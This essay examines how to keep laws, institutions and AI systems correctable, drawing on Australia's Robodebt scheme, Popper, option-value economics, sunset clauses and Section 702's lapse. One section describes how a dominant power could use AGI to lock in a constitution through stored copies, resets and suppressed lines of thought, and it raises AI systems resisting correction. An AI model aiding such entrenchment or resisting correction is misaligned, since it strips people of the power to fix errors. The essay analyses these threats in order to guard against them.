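# Designing institutions and AI systems that keep the future correctable

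## What it means to keep the future correctable

Correctability is people's lasting ability to notice that an arrangement is wrong, decide to change it and carry out the change. The arrangement may be a law, a public agency, a constitution, a treaty or software that makes decisions about people. Political philosophers have long asked how citizens can keep their governments open to correction. AI researchers have taken up the question more recently, because AI may change who can correct what.

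The opposite of a correctable future is lock-in, where changing an arrangement, a set of values or a group's hold on power has become impossible or prohibitively difficult. Entrenchment is milder and more common. It makes a rule or a ruler harder to remove than usual. A law that takes a two-thirds vote in parliament to repeal is mildly entrenched, while a dictator with a loyal army is much more so.

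A country can keep the same constitution for two centuries and still be correctable, provided its people could have changed it if they had wanted to. Their ability to make changes also has to last. A parliament that votes to abolish all future elections makes that choice freely, but it ensures that no later parliament can reverse it. Keeping the future correctable therefore requires preserving a few things, above all the means of correction.

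### Four steps, and a benefits system that failed at each

Correction takes four steps. Someone notices an error and can tell people with influence about it. A body with the authority to act then decides on a change, and someone carries it out. Each step depends on the one before, so doing one step well does not make up for failing at another. Moderate weaknesses also add up. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, all four would work only about 41 percent of the time.

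For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015, was supposed to recover welfare overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread a person's income for the tax year evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment from those who could not. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other 13. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight without work, which creates a false debt.

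People noticed the error before anyone received a debt notice. In November 2014, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services obtained advice that averaging did not fit the law. But the Department of Human Services was building the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior manager at Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The version that ministers approved that March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, so the people who had to decide did not know about the error.

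Objecting to the debts did not stop the averaging either. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, though it accepted the method in another 114. One tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled the method unlawful five times in 2017. These first-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. An appeal by the department would have made the cases public, but it did not appeal Carney's rulings or the similar ones that followed, and it continued averaging. When people complained publicly, the government chose "to go on the attack in the media against those who complained", according to the Royal Commission, a later public inquiry quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government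 Response* (2023).

The third step, deciding, failed at least twice. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, looked into the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the scheme complied with legislation. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January, started it again. In August 2018 outside lawyers drafted advice that averaging was impermissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. The government gave way only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019, almost five years after the first warning, that parts of the method broke social security law.

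Carrying out the correction has taken longer still. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) puts the first round of refunds at about A$746 million, for 381,000 people. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for some 125,000 claimants, which brought the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The work was still unfinished, as AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a further bill to keep tax and income tests from reducing the payments. No repair was possible for the people who had died by suicide.

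Much of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme came from the delay in stopping it. The Royal Commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response, officials carried out about 220,000 reviews before that point and about 929,000, roughly four in five, after it.

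The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended repairs at the same four steps. These included better channels for front-line staff to report problems, publication of significant tribunal rulings, a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and a three-month limit for departments to finalise draft legal advice or record why they had not. The government accepted these, at least in principle. Yet the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, doubted that rules alone would be enough. She wrote that prevention would depend "on the will of the government of the day", which had itself been the problem in Robodebt.

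### Popper's question

Australians could at least dismiss the ministers, and in May 2022 they elected a new government, which set up the Royal Commission. The philosopher Karl Popper put this power of dismissal at the centre of political theory. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed asking how people can organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as theorists had done since Plato. The older question invites the answer "the best" or "the wisest", but nobody knows how to get such rulers reliably. Writing in *The Economist*, Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, asked how to constitute the state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence".

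If the majority votes for a tyrant, anyone who believes the majority should rule must both accept the tyrant and oppose him. Other answers to "who should rule?" have the same problem, because the wisest person, for example, may wisely decide that somebody else should govern. Popper's test avoids this problem by asking whether the governed can dismiss their government peacefully, which does not assume that voters are right. Under a government that passes the test, a bad policy is better than submission to a tyranny, however benevolent, as long as people can still work for peaceful change. Popper concluded that no majority of any size should have the right to give away the power of dismissal.

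Popper's view of political reform is linked to his better-known work on science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted reformers to proceed by trial and error, changing one institution at a time and adjusting it in light of the results. Someone who remakes everything at once cannot tell which change did the harm, so the argument is as much about noticing errors as about deciding to fix them.

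Popper's question about removing rulers is narrower than correctability. Robodebt began under one prime minister, grew under another, and was defended under a third. It had ended before voters changed the governing party. Elections are poorly suited to fixing the way a program calculates income. But it makes sense to start with rulers, because those whom nobody can dismiss can block correction at every step.

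### Acts, rules and rulers

Besides bad rulers, a society may be unable to undo certain acts, because they destroy something that correction would need. Killing a person is the clearest example, and human extinction is the largest. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) counts extinction as a lock-in event. It also gives an example from the far future, in which independent groups settle space in different directions until no common decision can ever bind them again. Votes and courts can't reverse such acts, so any protection has to come beforehand, which is why waiting before acting is valuable.

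Unlike an irreversible act, an entrenched rule can still be changed, but changing it is harder. Most constitutions require more than a simple majority for an amendment, perhaps two thirds or three quarters. As Popper observed, this requirement itself shows that the constitution provides for the change. An entrenched ruler is a person or group whom the ruled cannot dismiss by any peaceful means. Popper thought that the ruled could remove such rulers only by a successful revolution, which meant that "in most cases" they could not remove them at all. Entrenched rulers are more dangerous than entrenched rules because they can rewrite the rules and commit irreversible acts.

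An arrangement is legally reversible if some person or body has the authority to undo it, and practically reversible if somebody also has the knowledge, means and willingness to do so. Robodebt was legally reversible throughout, because ministers could have stopped it at any time. A legally reversible arrangement can also become practically irreversible gradually. If an agency hands its casework to software and lets its experienced staff go, it keeps the legal right to switch the software off, but after ten years it may have nobody left who can do the work by hand.

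Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present choices can shape the very long run, objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry people most, those in power could change course at any time but never will. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore defines the term by what an exceptionally well-informed observer would predict. On this definition, a feature of the future is locked in once a wide range of possible outcomes has shrunk to a much smaller one. The Forethought essay concedes that this leaves no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence. For designing institutions, it is more useful to ask who can make the change. A dictatorship whose ruler might have a change of heart can be corrected by that one person, but everyone else is locked in.

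### Why AI raises the stakes

Popper argues in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that no ruler has ever been wholly unchecked, because even the most powerful tyrant depends on secret police, henchmen and hangmen, and has to make concessions to keep them. AI could remove that dependence. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, could automate every task its survival requires. If it also dominated the economy, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents, and could monitor those opponents cheaply. Soldiers and clerks who refused to carry out a bad order have often been the last obstacle to it, but a ruler with enough capable machines could do without them.

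AI can also make an instruction last longer. Rulers die and officials retire, and their successors care about other things. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, do not tire or age, and their operators can copy them exactly. The Forethought essay describes how a dominant power might use this to fix a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to enforce the text, give it authority over police and military systems, store copies in many places, and reload the original now and then to check that later versions had not strayed. To keep a system that continues learning from drifting from its first goals, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution could reset its systems to a tested state, take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different histories, or, in the extreme case, forbid any line of thought that might unsettle the original values. The claim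 is that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it assumes that somebody first learns to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. If nobody does and AI keeps growing more capable, the paper expects that AI systems with goals of their own could end up in charge, which would be no easier to correct.

### Who might break a safeguard, and what protects each step

The officials behind Robodebt misled a watchdog and ignored a tribunal, but their government stopped when it faced defeat in court. A capable actor, meaning a government, company, faction or AI system with the means to evade or break a safeguard, might not stop. A safeguard that works well against carelessness may do nothing against such an actor. Three kinds matter most. The first is a government, or a faction within it, which may command the police and write the laws that are supposed to bind it. The second is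 a company that holds the strongest AI, and so may understand and control systems its regulators rely on. The third is an AI system that resists people's attempts to correct it. These actors can also combine, as when a faction uses a company's models to seize power.

Designers have a fair number of devices to choose from, and each protects some steps more than others.

| Device | Step it mainly protects | How it helps |
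|---|---|---|
| Waiting before an irreversible act | Noticing | Leaves time for errors to show while a way back exists |
| Sunset clauses, which end a law or institution on a set date unless someone renews it | Deciding | Force a fresh decision, so that inaction no longer keeps a bad rule alive |
| Amendment rules | Deciding | Set how much agreement a change needs |
| Power divided among many bodies | Deciding | Keeps one captured body from settling everything |
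| Protected dissent | Noticing and saying so | Lets people report errors without ruin |
| Exit, the right and means to leave | Noticing and saying so | Makes failure visible and keeps alternatives going for comparison |
| Corrigible AI, which lets its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down without resistance | Carrying out | Keeps a decision to change the system from being an empty one |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Carrying out | Denies helpers to anyone who tries to block or abolish correction |
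| Limits on handing decisions to AI | Deciding and carrying out | Keep authority and working skill in human hands |

Some of these conflict with each other. A rule that many separate bodies must agree to any change will stop a faction from abolishing elections, but it will just as easily stop a reformer from fixing a benefits law that everyone can see is broken.

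## What waiting is worth and what it costs

Waiting before an irreversible act is the simplest of these devices, and economists have a precise account of its value, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and an article Claude Henry published the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out the basic model. A landowner can develop a tract now, or preserve it and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent. By the second period, the owner will know what each use of the land is worth.

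Traditional cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown future benefits with their averages and picks the use with the higher average. Fisher counts himself among the generations of analysts who did this. But an owner who waits can choose the better use in each case as it turns out. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

Here A and B are the future benefits of developing and preserving, and E is the probability-weighted average. Option value is never negative, because an owner who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It can be positive even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. It is zero unless the owner learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it.

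### A worked example

Suppose an irreversible step gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise. Taking it now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Suppose instead that the decision-maker can wait, which loses 1 either way but reveals whether the step is good. They then take the step only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average. Waiting is better by 2, even though the step was worth taking at the start, because avoiding a 30 percent chance of losing 10 is worth 3 and waiting loses only 1.

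In practice, the truth may not come out, or it may come out and change nothing. Let p be the chance that the step is good, L the loss if it is bad, and q the chance that, if it is bad, someone finds the error in time to act on it. Someone who waits will still take a bad step unless the error is found in time, so waiting avoids the loss with probability q(1 − p). If acting is best without new information, waiting is better than acting now when the losses caused by waiting are less than q(1 − p)L. These losses include any benefits missed during the delay, but the size of the possible gain does not otherwise matter, because a good step goes ahead either way.

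This assumes there are no false alarms. If an inquiry would wrongly stop one good step in ten, waiting loses another 0.7 in the example.

Option value can be large or minor, depending on the case. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation. But option value mattered considerably less there than conventional questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a small survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, people valued a year's delay to learn more at over three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

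### Weak institutions lower q

The value of q is roughly the chance that all four steps of correction work in time. If each step works four times in five, q is about 0.41 and waiting in the example is worth 0.41 × 3, or about 1.2, which is slightly more than it costs. If each step works three times in four, q falls to about 0.32 and waiting is worth about 0.95, which is less than it costs, so a small decline at every step is enough to reverse the decision.

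A longer wait before ministers approved Australia's Robodebt scheme would have achieved little as long as officials kept the legal problem from them. A pause is worth having if someone uses it to investigate and the people in charge will listen to the findings. Otherwise it is mostly a disadvantage. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can also mean missing the moment when an action would have worked.

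### The lock-in paradox

Some philosophers would wait much longer. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates what a good society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in any values or settling other star systems, because people today are probably wrong about a lot. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he asked listeners to imagine that second-century Rome had developed an extremely powerful technology. A tenth of the population owned slaves, and the elite watched people kill each other in the Colosseum. Even well-meaning Romans would have locked in terrible values. MacAskill thinks people now are better than the Romans but still very far from the best moral views.

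Over centuries, though, someone would probably try to end the debate by force. MacAskill therefore describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to keep values from being locked in. He argues that complete laissez-faire would leave the outcome to cultural evolution, and that the ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. *What We Owe the Future* favours free speech, fairly free migration and political experiments, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. Elections belong on that list too, for the reason Popper gave when he argued that no majority has the right to give away the power to dismiss a government.

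A reasonable test of whether a rule deserves this protection is whether it protects people's ability to change things rather than a particular result. Free speech helps people notice errors, and elections let them act on what they notice. An official religion or a fixed tax rate does neither. Some of MacAskill's proposals are harder to classify. For example, he suggests international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, by analogy with laws against monopoly. Such norms might keep one culture from dominating, but they would also dictate a result, and somebody would have to enforce them.

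Even the easy cases are not neutral, because openness and flexibility are themselves values, as Joshua Stein observes in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*. A community that believes it must silence heretics loses something real under a permanent guarantee of free speech. The best reply is that mistakenly protecting free speech is easier to correct than mistakenly imposing censorship, because free speech lets people say that the rule they inherited is a mistake and censorship doesn't. This justifies protecting a short list of rules, though it doesn't settle how hard they should be to amend.

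It is less clear who should draw up the list. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that any central power strong enough to run a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself freeze values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. MacAskill's reading of history supports the worry. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of many people who had gained power and immediately tried to lock in their ideology, and of none who had hired advisers to change it. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), published on the academic blog Crooked Timber, criticizes MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. Those institutions offer a way round the problem Hanson raises. If many separate bodies uphold the protected rules and must also follow them,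 no single body can rewrite the list.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since named the condition that all this is supposed to protect. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Aiming for it is like climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, which makes sense even before you know where you should end up. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like.

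MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Past utopias mostly look dreadful to later generations, and he expects today's would too. He also contrasts it with Popper's approach of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He likes much about that approach but doubts it is enough for a transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), because many huge problems would arrive at once and people would need some way to rank them.

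His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments win out over time. It also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement, so the idea contains the lock-in paradox.

Viatopia requires more than correctability. A poor, quarrelsome country with honest elections may be able to correct its mistakes without being on course for a near-best future. Viatopia is also harder to check. An observer can find out whether citizens are able to dismiss their government, but judging whether a society is on course for a near-best future requires some idea of what such a future contains. The conditions on the list are therefore more useful than the definition for anyone designing institutions.

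### The people who pay for delay

A delay that seems prudent to a planner can kill people. If a drug arrives a year late, the people it would have saved that year die. The *Viatopia* essay raises the same problem for AI, which could cure diseases sooner if developers went faster. Inaction can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows permanent warming in the meantime.

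The harm to these victims should count against waiting, and sometimes it should decide the question. It also limits how long a wait should last. Suppose that in the earlier example a year's investigation would catch a bad step half the time, and a second year would raise that to 70 percent. The first year gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and loses 1. The second gains only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and also loses 1, so the decision-maker should stop after one year. Where possible, a reversible trial is better than simply waiting, because some people benefit while everyone learns from the results.

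The people harmed by waiting are often alive and identifiable, while those it protects may not yet exist. Adding up gains and losses does not show that it is fair to burden one group for the sake of the other. The argument for waiting also applies only to irreversible steps. When a harmful program is already running, as Robodebt was, stopping it is usually the reversible choice, and delay mostly harms more people.

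### Drift

An open future can also get worse. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to MacAskill on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if moral progress is a random walk and the present is unusually good by luck, a thousand years of reflection might lead people back towards something worse. MacAskill replied that moral change is not random in general, because good arguments influence it, though he thinks their influence is unfortunately weak.

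That reply is weak, and some of MacAskill's other views weaken it further. He argues that slavery might not have been abolished, and that a society could have reached today's technology with slavery still widespread. If so, it is hard to be confident that the next few centuries will improve on the present. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that his biggest worry about a world of widely distributed power and trade was extortion, in which people threaten to do something terrible unless others pay them not to.

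But locking in today's values is only safer if they are good enough to keep forever, and the Roman case is a warning against assuming so. It is better to distinguish drift that people can reverse from drift that they can't. A country that adopts a cruel policy can still reverse it if it keeps its elections and free press, but may never get the chance if it abolishes them. Even a small risk of this adds up, since a 1 percent chance each year of permanently losing the means of correction comes to about 63 percent over a century. The danger of drift is therefore a good reason to protect those means, and a much weaker reason to freeze anything else.

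### Promises that can be revised

Freedom to change course also makes a promise less valuable to the person who receives it. A company that builds a power station can't get its money back if the government later changes the rules. The theory of option value therefore implies that the more freely a government can revise its policy, the more reason a firm has to wait before investing. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a paper on how firms make such decisions, concludes that stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates.

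Waiting can do much more harm between rivals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain an unbeatable lead. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000. On these assumptions, both should prefer to share unless one side's chance of winning exceeds about 92 percent. Two countries that wait until they are wiser may lose the deal, because once the winner is known, it has no selfish reason to share.

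An expiry date does not fully solve this. If both sides know that the agreement will soon end, each may race to be stronger when talks reopen, and the original deal may collapse early. A permanent deal has problems too, since no higher authority can make a great power keep its word. Forethought suggests that AI systems might enforce the terms even against the country that built them, and is more hopeful than not that some combination of methods would work. But an enforcer that neither country could overrule would itself be a lock-in, and would keep enforcing any mistakes in the treaty.

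People who sign early may also misjudge what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with share markets, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders gained much of the wealth. Forethought therefore proposes limits on early deals, such as barring anyone from staking more than perhaps 10 percent of their future resources, and ways to void agreements that were clearly unwise when people made them.

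A promise loses most of its value when one side can revise it alone. If changes need both sides' consent, each stays protected from the other, and they can still fix a mistake that hurts them both. A mistake that favours one side is harder to fix, because that side can refuse. Scheduled reviews can make agreement easier. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and Forethought thinks this provision arguably made the treaty possible. A 30-year wait would be riskier in a deal over advanced AI, because one country could gain an unbeatable lead over the others before the review, which no country could expect to do by getting ahead in Antarctica.

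## Laws and institutions that expire unless renewed

A treaty review like Antarctica's gives the parties an occasion to talk, but the treaty continues if they agree on nothing. A sunset clause is stricter because the arrangement ends unless someone renews it. Texas has applied sunset clauses to its state agencies since 1977, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure.

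Texas law gives each agency an end date, typically 12 years away. As the date approaches, the agency writes an evaluation of itself and the commission's staff investigate it, taking confidential comments from anyone affected. The staff first ask whether the state still needs the agency. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend. The legislature then considers a bill to continue the agency. If no such bill becomes law, the agency closes, with up to a year to wind up its business.

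An end date shifts the burden of passing legislation from a law's critics to its defenders. Repealing a permanent US federal law normally takes the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of the three can usually keep it in force. Once the law has an end date, all three must agree to renew it, and any one can let it expire. If each had a 50% chance of supporting the law, independently of the others, a permanent law would survive seven times in eight and an expiring one only one time in eight. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that the two kinds of law differ only in what happens by default, but that the default matters a great deal because passing any law is so difficult.

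The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton expected this to make legislators reconsider the army regularly and vote in front of their constituents, and to give the opposition a chance to warn the public at each vote. Gersen finds these benefits plausible but far from certain. Legislators may pass a law more readily because it is temporary, and then examine it less closely at renewal. Reviewers also depend on what officials tell them, as the ministers who approved Robodebt did.

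### Jefferson's 19 years

Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, including the constitution, to expire unless renewed. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it while they are alive but cannot burden it after their deaths. He argued that a man has no natural right to make the next occupant of his land pay his debts, and that a generation cannot leave its debts to the next because it has no more rights than the people in it. He thought the same reasoning ruled out perpetual laws.

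Jefferson calculated the length of a generation from a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year in which people died at the ages in the table. It would always have 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Because the number of adults stays the same, people who had been too young to have a say would by then make up half of all adults. He concluded that any debt, law or constitution would expire after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer would be "an act of force and not of right".

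Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations are already free because they can repeal laws they dislike. He replied that the power of repeal would be equivalent to automatic expiry only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But he saw that representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets various checks. He concluded that an expiring law is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

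Madison replied in February 1790. In Gersen's summary, he objected that nobody can say when one generation ends and the next begins, and that lobbying before each expiry would bring faction and instability. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* explains that he also thought people who benefit from improvements the dead left behind, such as the Constitution, owe the dead a debt.

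Madison was right that people come of age every day, so by Jefferson's principle a law binds someone who never agreed to it from the day after it passes. But that only makes 19 years somewhat arbitrary, and a legislature can choose a sensible term without knowing where a generation ends. The danger of instability is more serious, though mainly for constitutions. If a constitution lapses, people may have no agreed way to make the next one, which gives an advantage to whoever commands the army. Ordinary laws can lapse without this problem because the constitution still determines who can pass new ones. Madison himself had no objection to expiring statutes. Gersen describes how Madison proposed an end date for the first Congress's import duties, arguing that a permanent revenue law offended republican principles.

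### The arithmetic of renewal

An expiry date matters only if renewal can fail. A rule with a 90 percent chance of renewal at each review has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten reviews (0.9¹⁰). If the chance at each review is 99 percent, the chance of surviving ten rises to 90 percent, so routine renewal makes a rule almost permanent. Both figures assume that reviews are independent, but a rule that has passed five may be more likely to pass the sixth because people have made plans that depend on it.

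A high expiry rate isn't good in itself, because useful rules can expire too. Suppose legislators renew good rules 99 percent of the time and bad ones 90 percent of the time. After ten reviews, 90 percent of the good rules remain but only 35 percent of the bad ones. If legislators renewed both kinds 90 percent of the time, good rules would disappear as fast as bad ones.

Scholars disagree about whether temporary laws help legislators learn. Gersen argues that they do, especially about new risks, because each renewal lets legislators use what they have found out since the last vote. Kysar (2011) replies that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiration date provides no information by itself, but Texas has staff who investigate before each vote, so its record is a better test of sunset provisions than that of a legislature that only sets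 deadlines.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, about 7 percent of reviews, and abolished another 54 while transferring or consolidating their work. At the rate of outright abolition, an agency would have a roughly even chance of surviving ten reviews, or 120 years at 12-year intervals. The rate is probably higher for agencies that can be abolished, since the total includes reviews of bodies exempt from abolition. Nine of the 12 entities in the 2024-25 round were exempt, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

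Sunset review has most of its effect through changes to agencies that survive it. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, concludes that sunset review is best understood as a bargaining method that gives legislatures more influence over agencies. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that special interests have also used the process to enlarge government. It blames the "must pass" status of sunset bills.

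### What returns when a law lapses

In 1798 Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government. Congress set it to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began, and it did. The 1994 federal ban on certain assault weapons had a ten-year term and lapsed in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. The PATRIOT Act widened investigators' powers after the attacks of September 2001. Gersen reports that Congress renewed most of its temporary provisions in March 2006, after a three-month extension. Some of the remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to extend them in time.

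*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return if it lapsed. A legislator who likes that policy can refuse to renew. If a lapse would leave a country with no aviation safety inspectors, almost everyone will vote for renewal, however badly the inspectors do their job.

A sunset clause should come with a tolerable fallback in case the law or institution is not renewed. Texas abolished its Lottery Commission in 2025 by declining to pass a bill to renew it, after reviewers found that the commission had often been passive in critical functions. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, so legislators could abolish the commission without closing the lottery. That law also ordered another review in 2028-29.

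Expiry also can't undo everything that happened while a law was in force, so an end date doesn't protect against a power that can do irreversible harm before that date. *After the sunset* shows that a temporary law can affect behaviour after it expires. Some effects are much worse. Gersen's examples of temporary legislation include the laws that Turkey used to expel Armenians.

### Section 702 at its deadline

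Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the US government badly wanted to keep, reached its expiry date in 2026. It let agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The communications they collected included messages to and from Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant.

Congress passed section 702 in 2008 and set a new end date at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress generally changed the law when renewing it. The 2024 renewal combined a two-year extension with 56 reforms, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024,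 then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had already begun to restrain itself before the 2024 law, which made its existing internal approval procedures compulsory. The approaching deadline may have encouraged this restraint, though the figures alone can't establish that.

In April 2026 House leaders tried to renew the Section 702 surveillance power for five years and then for 18 months. Both votes failed, and Congress extended it only to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) describes a second extension, to 12 June. President Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed renewal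 after the announcement. The appointment was reasonable to consider, since the danger of a surveillance power depends partly on who holds it. The House voted down another extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next night for the first time, as EPIC had expected in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

Yet surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and a court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. Shortly before the lapse, two senior senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill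 the gap.

By early December 2026 Congress had still not restored the surveillance law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to extend it through the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes office. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid adequate debate and a vote. A legislator who dislikes the surveillance but wants to pay soldiers would have to vote for both or against both.

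The deadline shifted the burden from the program's critics to its supporters. Critics who had failed for years to win a warrant requirement could block the whole program by winning one vote in one chamber, and supporters then had to look for a way to revive it. But a better clause would set a short limit on how long old orders survive a lapse, bar the executive from recreating the power by decree, and require a separate vote on renewal. A legislature can repeal the separate-vote requirement when it becomes inconvenient, unless it is in the constitution.

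### Clocks that run on computation

William MacAskill wants to use expiry dates much more widely, because AGI could make it possible to enforce commitments indefinitely. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that all major new laws and institutions carry reauthorization clauses, which end them after a set period unless someone renews them. He thinks this is especially important for decisions that people do not yet know enough to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems or who may use resources in space. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* applies the idea to any institution that builds superintelligence. Temporary arrangements can also be easier to agree on, as the interim agreements behind the satellite network Intelsat suggest.

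The period could be 20 years, for example, or it could end after a certain amount of computation. MacAskill calls the second kind "subjective" time. If AI systems do most of the research and administration, a few years might bring as much change as several decades do now. If computation doubled every year, a review due after 20 years' worth of computation at the first year's pace would come in a little over four years.

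But somebody has to measure the computation, and a company or government that controls the data centres could under-report it to postpone a review. Faster computers also don't help people deliberate faster. If the limit arrived every few weeks, people would either renew automatically or leave the decision to AI. A sensible clause would set both a date and a computation limit, apply whichever comes first, and set a minimum time for the review.

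Some AI laws already have time limits. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI, was originally set to expire after one year, but in 2025 the state extended it to July 2027. In May 2025 the US House voted to stop states from enforcing many of their own AI laws for ten years, about four times as long as ChatGPT had then existed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In Texas, sunset reviewers must now ask whether each agency uses AI, how the agency oversees it, and how AI affects the agency's work.

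### Short commitments, extended step by step

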